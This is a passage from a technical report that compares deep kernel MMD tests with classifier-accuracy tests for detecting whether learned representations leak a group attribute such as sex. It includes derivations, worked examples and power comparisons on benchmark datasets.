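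Training tries to maximize J rather than MMD² alone, because MMD² can be increased just by scaling up the kernel. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant. The permutation threshold grows by the same factor, so the test's decisions stay the same. J divides MMD² by σ, which also grows by that factor, so the constant cancels.

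The full procedure is:

1. Split each group's vectors into a training set and a test set.
2. Take a batch of training vectors with equal numbers of women and men. With the current kernel, compute the estimate of MMD² and an estimate of σ², which is four times the variance of the row averages of H_ij.
3. Divide the estimated MMD² by √(σ² + λ). The constant λ, 10⁻⁸ in the experiments, prevents division by zero.
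4. Adjust the network's weights, ε and the widths of both Gaussian kernels slightly in the direction that raises this ratio. Return to step 2 and repeat for many batches.
5. Freeze the kernel and run the permutation test on the test set.

As with the witness test, the split spares the auditor from retraining after every shuffle.

Earlier work had used the same objective to tune simple kernels, without a proof that a kernel chosen on one sample would also do well on another. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove this for networks with bounded weights and kernels whose σ is not too close to zero. As the training set grows, the estimated ratio approaches the true J for all such kernels at once, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3). So if a single kernel has the highest J, the kernel with the highest estimated ratio converges to it.

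The theorem assumes that training finds the maximum, which gradient methods do not guarantee for neural networks. Its constants are also so large that, for a network with 100,000 parameters and a billion training vectors per group, the bound still allows an error above 100 in a ratio that was 0.034 for the four-code encoder. The theorem justifies the objective in the limit of large samples, but only experiments can show whether the objective works on realistic ones.

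The same analysis suggests how to divide N vectors between training and testing. The bound on power is best when the training set grows in proportion to (N√log N)^(3/4), which is slower than N, so the fraction used for training should fall as the dataset grows. The constant of proportionality is unknown in practice. The paper's comparison of two image collections used roughly half of the smaller one for training.

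A kernel test takes more arithmetic than a classifier test because it compares pairs of vectors. With 1,000 test vectors in each group, the similarity table has 4 million entries, and 200 shuffles require about 800 million additions. A witness test with stored scores needs 400,000 additions. Both numbers are small next to the computation needed to train a network, and Liu, Xu and colleagues found hardly any difference in total running time.

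### Classifier tests as kernel tests

Accuracy can itself be written as an MMD. Let f now be any trained classifier that answers "woman" when f(z) > 0. Let a be the share of women who get this answer, and b the share of men. Define a yes/no kernel:

k(x, y) = ¼ if the classifier answers "woman" for both x and y, and 0 otherwise.

Two women drawn independently both get the answer "woman" with probability a², two men with probability b², and a woman and a man with probability ab. It follows that

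MMD² = ¼(a² + b² − 2ab) = ¼(a − b)²,

and so MMD = ½|a − b|. By the formula derived earlier, the classifier's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½(a − b). Therefore

MMD = |balanced accuracy − ½|.

The difference in mean scores corresponds to the linear kernel k(x, y) = f(x)f(y). Since x and y are independent draws, the mean of the product is the product of the means. With m_P and m_Q for the mean scores of women and men,

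MMD² = m_P² + m_Q² − 2m_P m_Q = (m_P − m_Q)²,

and MMD = |m_P − m_Q|. A linear kernel can also use a whole list of features, k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), in which case the MMD is the distance between the groups' average features. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which computes the features once and then permutes the group labels.

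Both identities hold exactly for held-out samples if the estimate of the MMD includes the pairs with i = j. The unbiased estimate leaves those pairs out, which is one reason Liu, Xu and colleagues call the accuracy test "almost a special case" of the MMD test. Because of the absolute value, an MMD test also rejects if the classifier does much worse than chance, whereas the usual accuracy test rejects only if it does better. Allowing for both directions raises the threshold, so for a true accuracy of 52% and 1,000 held-out vectors, the power falls from 35% to 24%.

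The best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so the identities also imply that the largest MMD any yes/no kernel of this form can give is TV/2. For the four-code encoder, this maximum is 0.02.

Kernel tests are therefore more general than classifier tests. The deep kernel can approximate either kind of classifier test as closely as one likes. If φ outputs only 0 or 1, ε is near zero and q is very wide, its MMD² is proportional to (a − b)². If φ instead outputs a single score and κ is also very wide, its MMD² is nearly proportional to (m_P − m_Q)². With unlimited training data and perfect optimization, the highest J in the deep family could therefore not be lower than that of the classifier statistics it can approximate.

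### Why the larger family can still lose

On finite data, the auditor has to use the kernel that training finds, which may not be the best in the family. A more flexible family can also fit more chance patterns in the training set. A deep kernel test has a further disadvantage, which appeared in the four-code example. It learns a representation in training and still has to estimate the witness function from the test vectors, whereas a classifier test learns the whole witness function in training and only evaluates it on the test set. This second estimate can correct for mediocre training, but it mostly adds noise if training has already found a nearly ideal witness.

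In ablation experiments, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a flexible kernel alone is not enough for high power. They kept the network architecture fixed and varied the kernel and the training objective. When they trained the network as an ordinary classifier, a deep kernel on its features had an average power of 60% over four datasets, against 66% for a linear kernel, which compares mean scores. When they trained for J instead, the deep kernel had more power, 76% against 70%. Training the deep kernel to maximize MMD² without dividing by σ gave 65%.

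The deep kernel had significantly more power than a test of mean classifier scores on two of the four datasets, but the difference was not significant on the other two, Blob and a set of particle-physics measurements. Wei and colleagues write that classifier tests are often weaker than MMD tests, but they cite this same paper, so their remark is not independent evidence.

Adding more kernels can also reduce power. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared a test that combined 20 kernels on Blob with tests that used five of those kernels, picked at random. Some of the five-kernel tests did better. The paper attributes this to weak kernels, which add noise, and to kernels that closely resemble others, which add little new information even if they are powerful on their own.

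Their own test learns a small set of kernels together. It stacks the MMD² estimates into a vector U and computes n² UᵀΣ⁻¹U, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimates under P = Q. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to kernels that provide redundant information. At test time, the method transforms the estimates to reduce their correlations and keeps only the components whose signs match those in training. If P = Q, each component passes about half the time, and the test's threshold accounts for this selection to keep the false positive rate at 5%.

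### Other recent tests

Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, use several kernels for a different reason. The result of training depends on the network's random starting weights, so they train deep kernels from different starting points and average them. They test whether two interventions, such as two medical treatments, lead to the same distribution of outcomes when those outcomes are images, texts or graphs. They maximize the same kind of signal-to-noise ratio, but their safeguard has a different form. Each kernel is a weighted average of a learned kernel and a characteristic one, with a minimum weight w on the characteristic kernel. The resulting MMD² is at least w times the average MMD² of the characteristic kernels. This sets a lower limit on the signal that remains if training fails, but it does not guarantee any particular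 power.

Wei and colleagues adapt the method to groups of unequal size, which are common in audits. The training procedure above uses equal numbers from each group, so its batches would not reflect the data in Adult, where about two thirds of the people are men. Wei and colleagues derive the standard deviation of the estimate for any ratio of group sizes and train the kernel to maximize the corresponding J. In an experiment with eight times as many training images from one collection as from the other, using the actual ratio in both training and testing raised power from 82% to nearly 100%. In the theory, n becomes the harmonic mean of the two group sizes, 2/(1/n_women + 1/n_men), which is always less than twice the size of the smaller group, however large the other group is. An audit with 1,000 women and 8,000 men is roughly equivalent to one with 1,778 of each.

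Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025) avoid permutations in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*. They arrange the data in pairs of one woman and one man and go through the pairs in order. For each new pair, they estimate the witness f from the earlier pairs only, then subtract its value for the man from its value for the woman. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by an estimate of its standard deviation.

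If P = Q, the new woman and the new man come from the same distribution, so the expected difference is zero whatever the earlier pairs looked like. A running total of such differences is called a martingale, and a central limit theorem for martingales shows that the statistic approaches a standard normal distribution. The auditor can therefore reject P = Q when the statistic exceeds 1.645, without any shuffling. Computing the statistic still takes on the order of n² operations, but the auditor does it only once instead of once per permutation. The test also uses all the test data, because each pair serves first as a test case and then helps estimate the witness for later pairs.

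The test loses a little power. When P ≠ Q and n is large, the variance of the average is about 5/4 that of the usual MMD² estimate, because early pairs rely on a witness estimated from very few vectors. In simulations, the test had slightly less power than the permutation version. It did about as well as the cross-MMD test (a fast alternative that compares vectors only across two halves of the data) and better than two other fast tests. Its cap on false positives is also only approximate in finite samples, while the permutation test's cap is exact.

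The proof does not cover a kernel chosen using the vectors being tested. A kernel trained on a separate set avoids this problem, so the auditor could combine the martingale test with a deep kernel. The benefit would be modest. Wei and colleagues observe of a related permutation-free test that training the kernel usually takes far more computation than the permutations do.

*A Martingale Kernel Independence Test* (2026) extends the method to testing whether two variables are independent, again with a normal threshold and no permutations. Independence tests would suit an audit of leakage about exact age, which doesn't divide naturally into two groups.

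Other proposals change the statistic and keep the kernel. *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) starts from the fact that tests based on the plain MMD are not optimal for worst-case detection. Normalized versions account for how much the features vary within the groups, but they take more computation. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales the MMD by the size of the groups' average feature lists. The rescaled distance is meant for closeness testing, which checks whether P and Q differ by more than a chosen tolerance. With the tolerance set to zero, the rescaled distance also had more power than the plain MMD with the same kernels, including deep ones.

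*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) keeps the split into training and test data but uses neither a kernel nor a classifier. It fits a separate generative model to each group and derives a witness function from the two models, so neither model is trained directly to tell the groups apart.

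## Why near-chance accuracy can hide a difference between groups

Under ideal conditions, a classifier and a kernel test cannot disagree. Suppose the two groups are equally large, the probe is the best possible classifier, and the auditor has unlimited data, so that chance plays no part. If P = Q, every classifier, good or bad, has a true accuracy of exactly 50%, as Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, point out. If P ≠ Q, TV is positive, so the best possible accuracy, (1 + TV)/2, exceeds 50%. The MMD with a characteristic kernel exceeds zero in exactly the same cases. (Differences that exist only among people with the same true outcome, and cancel in the pooled data, escape both measures.)

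Real audits have limited data, often compare groups of unequal size and rarely use the best possible probe. Even under ideal conditions, an accuracy above 50% may be only 50.5%, which many readers would mistake for chance.

### One person and a thousand people

Suppose Z is a single number. In both groups it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the women's mean is 0.1 higher than the men's. The best classifier answers "woman" for every value above the midpoint between the two means. It is right about a woman unless her value lies more than 0.05 below the women's mean, and the same holds for men in reverse, so its accuracy is

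Φ(0.05) = 52.0%.

The difference between the average of 1,000 women and the average of 1,000 men has a standard error of √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045, so the true difference of 0.1 is 2.24 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects above 1.645 standard errors, so its power is Φ(2.24 − 1.645) = 0.72. With 2,000 people in each group, the true difference is 3.16 standard errors and the power is 0.94.

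The two results are compatible because accuracy describes how much one vector reveals about one person, while the test pools weak evidence from thousands of people. The accuracy stays at 52.0% however many vectors the auditor collects. An attacker could sometimes pool evidence too. For example, an attacker may know that k vectors all come from people of the same sex, such as patients on a single-sex ward. A guess of their sex based on the average of those vectors is correct with probability Φ(0.05√k), which is 52% for one vector, 69% for 100 and 94% for 1,000.

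Some researchers prefer accuracy because it measures the size of a difference and does not grow with the sample size. In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017) accept this but reply that statistics has other measures of effect size, such as the difference in means divided by the standard deviation (0.1 in the example). They do consider accuracy irreplaceable when the question is whether a particular predictor can extract the information, as in a brain–computer interface.

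### What thresholding discards

On these data, the accuracy test has less power than a test of means, even if the auditor already has the ideal classifier and can use every vector for testing. That classifier's true accuracy is 0.5199. With 1,000 people in each group, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the accuracy test a power of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the test of means. With 2,000 in each group, the powers are 0.81 and 0.94.

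The classifier is the best possible one, so the loss comes entirely from replacing each value with a yes or no. The signal-to-noise ratios of the two statistics show how much this costs. Let δ be the difference between the means. If the witness is the value itself, both groups have a variance of 1, and

SNR(value) = δ / √[2(1 + 1)] = δ/2.

For the yes/no answer, ε = Φ(δ/2) − ½. The normal curve has a height of 1/√(2π) at its centre, so for small δ this is approximately δ/(2√(2π)). The answer's standard deviation is about ½, which gives

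SNR(answer) ≈ 2ε ≈ δ/√(2π).

Power depends on √n × SNR. To reach the same power, the accuracy test therefore needs more vectors by a factor of

[(δ/2) / (δ/√(2π))]² = π/2 ≈ 1.57.

An auditor who wants a familiar performance measure can use AUC instead of accuracy. AUC depends on how the scores rank people, so it keeps much of the information that thresholding discards. Testing whether AUC exceeds ½ is the same as running a Mann–Whitney test, a classical rank test. For normal data, this test needs only π/3 ≈ 1.05 times as many people as the test of means. The true AUC in the example is 0.528, which looks as close to chance as the 52.0% accuracy.

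| Statistic | Power, 1,000 per group | Power, 2,000 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1,240 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1,300 |
| Accuracy of the ideal classifier | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1,940 |

Medical statisticians have long complained about the same loss of information. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) summarizes a study of 21,435 clinical trials that Erik wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Two thirds of the trials had a yes/no outcome, often because researchers had split a continuous measurement at a cutoff. These trials were larger on average than those with a numerical outcome, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Kübler and colleagues found that thresholding a classifier's probabilities always reduced statistical power in their experiments.

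A reader's comment on Erik's post gives an apparent counterexample. If both groups have a mean of 0 but their standard deviations are 1 and 2, a test of means has no power, yet a cutoff at −0.5 reveals a difference, with 31% of the first group and 40% of the second below it. But the raw value is a poor witness function for a difference in spread. The ideal witness function h* would give high scores to one group's typical values, both positive and negative, and thresholding h* would still lose information.

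How much thresholding costs depends on how unevenly the evidence is spread across people. Let g = h*(z) − ½, the distance of the ideal score from indifference. When leakage is weak and the groups are equal, the penalty is approximately

mean of g² / (mean of |g|)².

This equals π/2 for two normal distributions with slightly different means. It is 1, its lowest possible value, if every vector is equally informative. It can also be very large, as when an encoder reveals the sex of 1% of people with certainty and carries no information about the sex of the rest. The best possible accuracy is then 50.5%. A permutation test on the ideal scores rejects P = Q once the held-out set contains five revealing vectors, because shuffled labels would match all five only about one time in 32. A held-out set of about 670 vectors contains that many with 80% probability. The accuracy test also counts the guesses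 for the other 99%. If the probe guesses "woman" for half of those people and "man" for the other half, the test needs about 62,000 held-out vectors for the same power.

Thresholding also reduces the test's power when samples are small, as Rosenblatt and colleagues emphasize. Accuracy can then take only a few values, so the false-positive rate often has to be lower than the 5% that the significance level allows. With 25 held-out vectors, 17 correct answers give a p-value of 5.4%, which is just too high. The test has to require at least 18, which happens by chance only 2.2% of the time. A probe with a true accuracy of 65% gets at least 18 correct in 31% of samples, but would get at least 17 correct in 47%.

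### The majority-rate trap

When one group is larger, plain accuracy can miss a difference between the groups however much data the auditor has. For example, with 760 men and 240 women, an encoder might pass on only one yes/no feature, which is present in 40% of the men and 60% of the women.

| | Men | Women | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 304 | 144 | man |
| Feature absent | 456 | 96 | man |

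Men outnumber women in both rows, so the most accurate classifier always predicts "man". Its accuracy is 76%, the same as the majority rate, and an auditor who compares the two numbers would conclude that the feature reveals nothing about sex. A probe that predicted "woman" whenever the feature is present and "man" otherwise would correctly classify 60% of the women and 60% of the men. Its balanced accuracy would be 60%, which corresponds to a TV of 0.2, but its plain accuracy would also be 60%, 16 points below the majority rate.

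Answering "woman" raises plain accuracy only for vectors whose likelihood ratio p(z)/q(z) exceeds 760/240 = 3.17, where p is the density among women and q is the density among men. In the example, the ratio is at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, but much stronger leakage can also stay under the limit. If every woman and 32% of the men had the feature, 240 women and 243 men would have it, and the most accurate answer would still be "man" for everyone. Yet the best balanced accuracy would be 84%, and a lender who approved exactly the people with the feature would approve all of the women and about a third of the men.

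If the larger group makes up a share m of the data, the best possible plain accuracy can equal the majority rate even when the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' representations is as high as (2m − 1)/m. For the encoder that reduced a probe's accuracy on Adult to the majority rate of 66%, this limit is 0.48. Even if no probe could have been more accurate, that result alone is compatible with a balanced accuracy as high as 74%.

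The same problem can occur when the representation is not coarse. Suppose the group with the higher mean makes up 24% of the data in the example of the two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.1. The most accurate classifier then predicts this smaller group only for values more than 11.5 standard deviations above the midpoint between the means, so in practice it never does.

Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) prove in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* that when the groups differ in size, no test that uses only the most accurate classifier's answers can detect every difference between them, even with unlimited data. In the example with the yes/no feature, the classifier gives the same answer for everyone, so its answers contain no information about Z.

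Computing balanced accuracy afterwards does not help, because a probe that always answers "man" still scores 50%. The auditor also has to change the probe's answers, either by giving the smaller group more weight in training, as Kübler and colleagues do, or by lowering the cutoff for answering "woman". The estimated probability that a person is a woman is 144/448 = 32% with the feature and 96/552 = 17% without it. Both are below the usual cutoff of 50%, but a cutoff of 24%, the share of women in the data, separates them. Hediger and colleagues prove that using this share as the cutoff always gives the highest possible balanced accuracy. In practice, they estimate the share from the training data alone, which keeps the test valid.

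With the cutoff at 24%, the probe in the example scores 60% balanced accuracy. If P = Q, balanced accuracy in a held-out sample of 760 men and 240 women would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so 60% is more than five standard deviations above chance.

AUC needs neither weights nor a cutoff. It depends only on how the probe ranks a random woman against a random man, so the group sizes don't matter. In the example, the woman has the feature and the man lacks it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of such pairs. In another 48%, both or neither have it, and these ties count half. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, even for a probe that always answers "man", as long as the auditor computes the AUC from its probabilities instead of its answers.

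### A probe that falls short of the best

Balanced accuracy and AUC both depend on what the probe has learned. If it has learned the wrong function, neither will reveal the difference.

Suppose Z has two entries, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Among women the entries have a correlation of 0.5, and among men a correlation of −0.5. If they follow a normal distribution, the best classifier checks whether the two entries have the same sign and answers "woman" if they do. Its accuracy is

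½ + arcsin(0.5)/π = 66.7%,

so TV is one third. Either entry on its own has the same distribution in both groups and reveals nothing.

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the entries with a cutoff, and is usually trained by logistic regression. At zero weights, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights depends only on the difference between the group means. That difference is zero here, and because logistic loss is convex, zero weights minimize it. The probe then gives everyone a score of ½. With a finite sample, the weights differ slightly from zero by chance, and held-out accuracy stays around 50%. More data only brings the weights closer to zero. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, make the same point about Fisher's linear discriminant for normal data with equal covariances, where its true accuracy exceeds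 50% only if the means differ.

A kernel two-sample test with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 can detect this difference. The MMD² for these two groups is about 0.040, and with only 100 people in each group the test would reject P = Q more than 90% of the time. The probe could also detect the difference if the auditor gave it the product of the two entries as a third input or used a more flexible classifier. Hediger and colleagues tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on two samples of 300 vectors with five entries. The samples differed only in that two of the entries had a correlation of 0.8 in one of them, and the test rejected P = Q with a p-value of 0.0099.

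A probe of the right kind can still fail for lack of data. Let Z have 512 independent entries with a variance of 1, and let the group means lie a distance of Ψ = 0.5 apart. The best classifier is linear. It projects each vector onto the line through the two means and has an accuracy of Φ(0.25) = 59.9%. The auditor does not know this line and has to estimate it from the training averages. With n training vectors per group, the estimated difference between the means consists of the true difference, of length 0.5, and random noise of length √(2 × 512/n) in other directions. The noise turns the estimated direction away from the true one by an angle θ, where

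cos θ = Ψ / √(Ψ² + 2d/n),

and d is the number of entries. Only the part of the true difference that lies along the estimated direction helps the probe, so its accuracy is Φ(½ Ψ cos θ). This is the same as the formula that Ramdas and colleagues use, which becomes exact as n and d grow in proportion.

| Training vectors per group | Angle from the best direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81° | 51.5% |
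| 500 | 71° | 53.3% |
| 5,000 | 42° | 57.4% |
| 50,000 | 16° | 59.5% |
| Unlimited | 0° | 59.9% |

Too little training has the same effect as too little data. If the auditor stops training while the probe's direction is still 71° off, the probe's accuracy will be 53.3% however many vectors are available.

With 1,000 vectors per group, half of them used for training, the accuracy test has a power of about 67%. A direct test, which sums the squared differences between the group averages over all 512 entries, has a power of about 97%. It doesn't learn a direction, so it needs no training set and can use all 1,000 vectors per group. It would reach 67% with about 560 vectors per group.

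Ramdas and colleagues show that, for weak differences, the number of vectors needed to detect a shift grows with √d, while the number needed to learn a good classifier grows with d. If the representation has four times as many entries, the direct test needs about twice as many vectors, but the probe needs four times as many to keep its accuracy. They also show that the accuracy test follows the √d rule and is worse than the best possible test by only a constant factor. An inaccurate classifier can therefore still give a reasonable test, provided the auditor tests its 53% against chance and does not dismiss it as close to 50%.

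Settings that suit prediction may also be wrong for testing. Most classifiers use regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. Rosenblatt and colleagues conclude from simulations that testing needs less regularization than prediction when the signal is strong. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review that covers a later version of their work, notes that that version offers no theoretical results, so it is unclear how far the advice extends beyond the simulated cases.

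### When the kernel misses the difference

A probe can also find leakage that a kernel test misses. Suppose the first entry of Z is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, while the second is random noise with a standard deviation of 100 in both groups. A decision tree can split the data on the first entry and classify everyone correctly.

Suppose we instead use an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel whose width is the median distance between two vectors. This "median heuristic" is a common default, and Hediger and colleagues use it for one of the kernel tests in their comparison. The noise determines almost all of the distance between two people, so the median is about 95. With a kernel that wide, a difference of 1 in the first entry reduces the similarity of two people by less than 0.01%. MMD² is positive, as it must be when P and Q differ and the kernel is characteristic, but it is only about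 0.00006. If P and Q were equal, the estimate from 1,000 people of each sex would still exceed 0.0015 in 5% of samples, and that threshold is about 25 times the true value. The test would therefore reject barely more often than if P and Q were equal. It would need tens of thousands of people of each sex to detect a difference that can be detected with the tree from a handful.

With a kernel width of 1, the test detects the difference between the sexes. Most pairs then have a similarity close to zero, but pairs with nearly the same noise show the difference clearly. MMD² rises to about 0.0056, while the threshold falls to about 0.0003. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before computing distances would also help, as would training the kernel to maximize the test's power.

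This fix does not always work with a single kernel width, as the Blob data showed. Which method works better depends on how P and Q differ. In Hediger and colleagues' simulations, random forests tended to do very well when the distributions of individual entries differed, even if only a few did. Kernel tests were often preferable when each entry had the same distribution in both groups and the groups differed mostly in how the entries depended on one another.

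## How often each test detects a real difference at a given sample size

Theory predicts how many extra vectors an accuracy test needs to detect one simple kind of difference, a shift in the mean of normally distributed vectors. For most other differences, the only evidence is experimental, and two well-known benchmarks rank classifier tests and learned kernels in opposite orders. Much of that conflict comes from how carefully each team tuned its classifiers.

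### The cost of using accuracy

Suppose the vectors in both groups have d entries and follow normal distributions with the same known covariance. After rescaling, the entries are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and the group means lie a distance of Ψ apart. With n vectors per group, no test can guarantee more power against all shifts of this size than the direct test from the 512-entry example, which sums the squared differences between the group averages. For a weak shift, its power at the 5% level is

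power ≈ Φ[nΨ²/√(8d) − 1.645].

Ramdas and colleagues derive the matching formula for the accuracy of Fisher's linear discriminant in the final version of their paper, which appeared in 2021 with Ilmun Kim as first author. If the auditor trains on half of the data and tests on the other half, then

power ≈ Φ[nΨ²/√(8πd) − 1.645].

Both formulas depend on n, Ψ and d in the same way, so statisticians say the two tests have the same rate. The constants differ by a factor of √π, so the accuracy test needs about 1.77 times as many vectors to reach the same power.

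Part of this cost comes from splitting the data and part from thresholding the scores. With n/2 training vectors per group, the cosine of the angle θ between the estimated direction and the best one is about Ψ√n/(2√d). Along the estimated direction, the mean scores of the two groups differ by Ψ cos θ. The difference between two averages of n/2 held-out scores has a standard error of 2/√n, so in a test of mean scores the true difference amounts to

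Ψ cos θ × √n/2 = nΨ²/√(16d)

standard errors. The direct test has √(8d) in the denominator, so splitting the data costs a factor of √2. Turning the scores into yes/no answers divides the number of standard errors by a further √(π/2), which changes √(16d) into √(8πd).

With an ideal classifier, thresholding raised the required number of vectors by a factor of π/2, or 1.57. Here the factor is only √(π/2), or 1.25, because additional vectors both improve the classifier and reduce the noise in the test.

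The paper simulates groups of 200 vectors with 200 entries each. If the means are 0.75 apart, slightly more exact versions of these formulas give a power of about 82% for the direct test, 59% for a test of mean scores and 44% for the accuracy test. In the simulations, the accuracy test's power nearly matched the theoretical value, especially for small shifts.

The factor of 1.77 holds for groups of equal size and an even split between training and testing. Other proportions make the accuracy test worse. The factor is the same when the covariance is unknown, if both the classifier and the direct test ignore correlations and rescale each entry by its estimated standard deviation.

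The penalty is smaller for heavy-tailed distributions such as the multivariate t, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. For the multivariate t, the penalty depends on the density of a single standardized entry at its centre. With five degrees of freedom, the factor falls to about 1.44, provided the power of the direct test still depends only on the covariance.

For other classifiers and distributions, the paper gives a weaker guarantee. If the classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin as the sample size grows, the power of the accuracy test approaches 100%. This holds even for a permutation test with 20 random shuffles. The auditor cannot tell from this guarantee how many vectors the test needs.

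### Why other papers give 2.5 or 6.3

Rosenblatt and colleagues quote a much larger penalty. In their 2017 preprint, they conclude that Fisher's discriminant needs at least 2π ≈ 6.3 times as many observations as Hotelling's T², and call the accuracy test "remarkably inefficient". They derive this number from the 2016 draft by Ramdas and colleagues, whose formula for the power of the accuracy test is

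power ≈ Φ[nΨ²/√(16πd) − 1.645].

Compared with the direct test, this gives a factor of √(2π), or about 2.5. The draft's value for the variance of the held-out error rate, 1/(2n), is too large. The error rate is an average over n answers, n/2 from each group, and each answer has a variance of at most ¼, so the variance of the average is at most 1/(4n). Using 1/(4n) instead changes the factor to √π, which matches the published version.

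The 6.3 comes from squaring 2.5. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a standard theorem about tests whose power depends on √n times the signal strength. If one such test has a signal-to-noise ratio k times lower than another, it needs k² times as much data. In the formulas above, however, power depends on n rather than √n when d is fixed, so k times as much data is enough.

Squaring would be correct if the number of entries grew in proportion to the number of people, because n/√d would then grow like √n. But the two tests would then use vectors of different lengths, while an auditor has a representation of fixed length. In the example with 512 entries, the accuracy test reached 67% power with 1,000 vectors per group, and the direct test reached it with about 560. The ratio of 1.79 supports the smaller factor.

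The penalty can be larger when vectors have few entries and there is enough data for the classifier to find almost exactly the right direction. More training data then no longer helps, and power depends on √n. Splitting the data doubles the sample needed and thresholding multiplies it by π/2, so the classifier needs π ≈ 3.1 times as many people as a test of means along the same direction that uses all the data. Neither setting gives a factor of 6.3. In the earlier example with one number per person, the test of means needed 1,240 people per group for 80% power and the ideal classifier needed 1,940. Adding another 1,940 per group for training brings the classifier's total to 3,880, which is 3.1 times 1,240.

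### Forty observations

These formulas are approximations for large samples, but many studies have little data. Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated datasets of 40 observations, each with 23 independent entries, which is about the size of one person's dataset in a brain-imaging study. The group means differed by 0, ¼ or ½ in every entry. The two non-zero shifts are large by the standards of this report, since the best possible classifiers would be 73% and 88% accurate. For each shift, they generated 1,000 datasets and ran permutation tests with 300 shuffles.

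Some of the tests used the accuracy of Fisher's discriminant or a linear support vector machine, both of which separate the groups with a flat boundary. Others compared means, using Hotelling's T² or variants of it for high-dimensional data. The tests of means had more power than the accuracy tests, most visibly for the shift of ¼. With 20 observations per group, even a T² test that knows the true covariance has a power of only about 55% for that shift.

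The paper's main explanation is the coarseness of accuracy, which, as described earlier, can keep the false-positive rate below the permitted 5%. This effect seems too small to explain most of the gap. If the 40 answers were independent coin tosses, the test would need at least 26 correct, which happens by chance 4.0% of the time, not far below 5%.

An experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. The team let the tests reject at random in borderline cases, just often enough to raise the false-positive rate to 5%, but this barely increased the accuracy tests' power. Averaging accuracy over many resampled training sets, which gives it more finely spaced values, did raise power, but not to the level of the tests of means.

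The coarseness of accuracy lowers the detection rate much more when the auditor measures accuracy on the training data. In 23 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate most random labellings of 40 points. The true and shuffled labels then both give accuracy near 100%, so the test can barely distinguish them.

The paper gives three other causes. Cross-validation and held-out sets use data inefficiently, the classifiers were regularized more than is ideal for testing, and the simulated difference was a shift in means, which the competing tests are designed to detect. The last cause affects how far the result generalizes. The advantage of the tests of means was smaller with heavy-tailed data, as the theory predicts. When the data were correlated and the shift was in a direction with little variation, neither kind of test was clearly better, and the unregularized tests did best.

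The team also used brain recordings from about 200 people who each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. They tested thousands of small, overlapping brain regions for a difference between the two kinds of sound, with the same limit on false discoveries for both methods. A test of means found a difference in 1,232 regions, and a test based on the accuracy of a support vector machine found one in 441, of which 399 were among the 1,232. Neither test's power can be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many regions truly respond differently. But finding almost three times as many regions under equal error control suggests that the test of means had considerably more power.

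### Learned kernels on physics data and images

A test of means has no power if the groups have the same mean, however different they are otherwise. Ramdas and colleagues therefore recommend a specialized test when the auditor can specify the expected difference in advance and a powerful test for it exists. When the data are abundant or highly structured, as with images, and the difference is hard to specify, they recommend a flexible method, such as a test based on a neural network's accuracy.

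Liu, Xu and colleagues compared several flexible methods with their deep kernel. They trained each method on one part of the data, applied the resulting test to 100 random subsets of the rest, and counted how often it rejected P = Q. They repeated this ten times, and used permutation thresholds for both the classifier tests and the kernel tests.

The first dataset, Higgs, has four measurements from each simulated particle collision. P comes from collisions that produce no Higgs boson and Q from collisions that do. The measurements are only weakly related to whether a Higgs boson was present. The second dataset pairs handwritten digits from MNIST with imitations from a generative neural network. In the third, P is the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and Q is CIFAR-10.1, a later collection meant to reproduce it.

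| Data | Sample size | Accuracy | Mean score | Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 2,000 | 18.3% | 23.2% | 29.1% | 30.4% |
| Higgs | 5,000 | 59.2% | 44.7% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| Higgs | 8,000 | 89.2% | 87.8% | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| MNIST | 200 | 19.3% | 23.4% | 18.8% | 55.5% |
| MNIST | 400 | 64.6% | 70.6% | 36.3% | 99.6% |
| MNIST | 600 | 100% | 97.7% | 61.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR | 1,031 | 45.2% | 52.9% | 31.6% | 74.4% |

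The deep kernel did best or tied for best in every row, but its advantage varied a lot. Interpolating between the tested sample sizes gives the size needed for 80% power. On Higgs, the accuracy test needs about 7,100 and the deep kernel about 6,200, which is 13% less. On MNIST, they need about 490 and 310, a reduction of more than a third.

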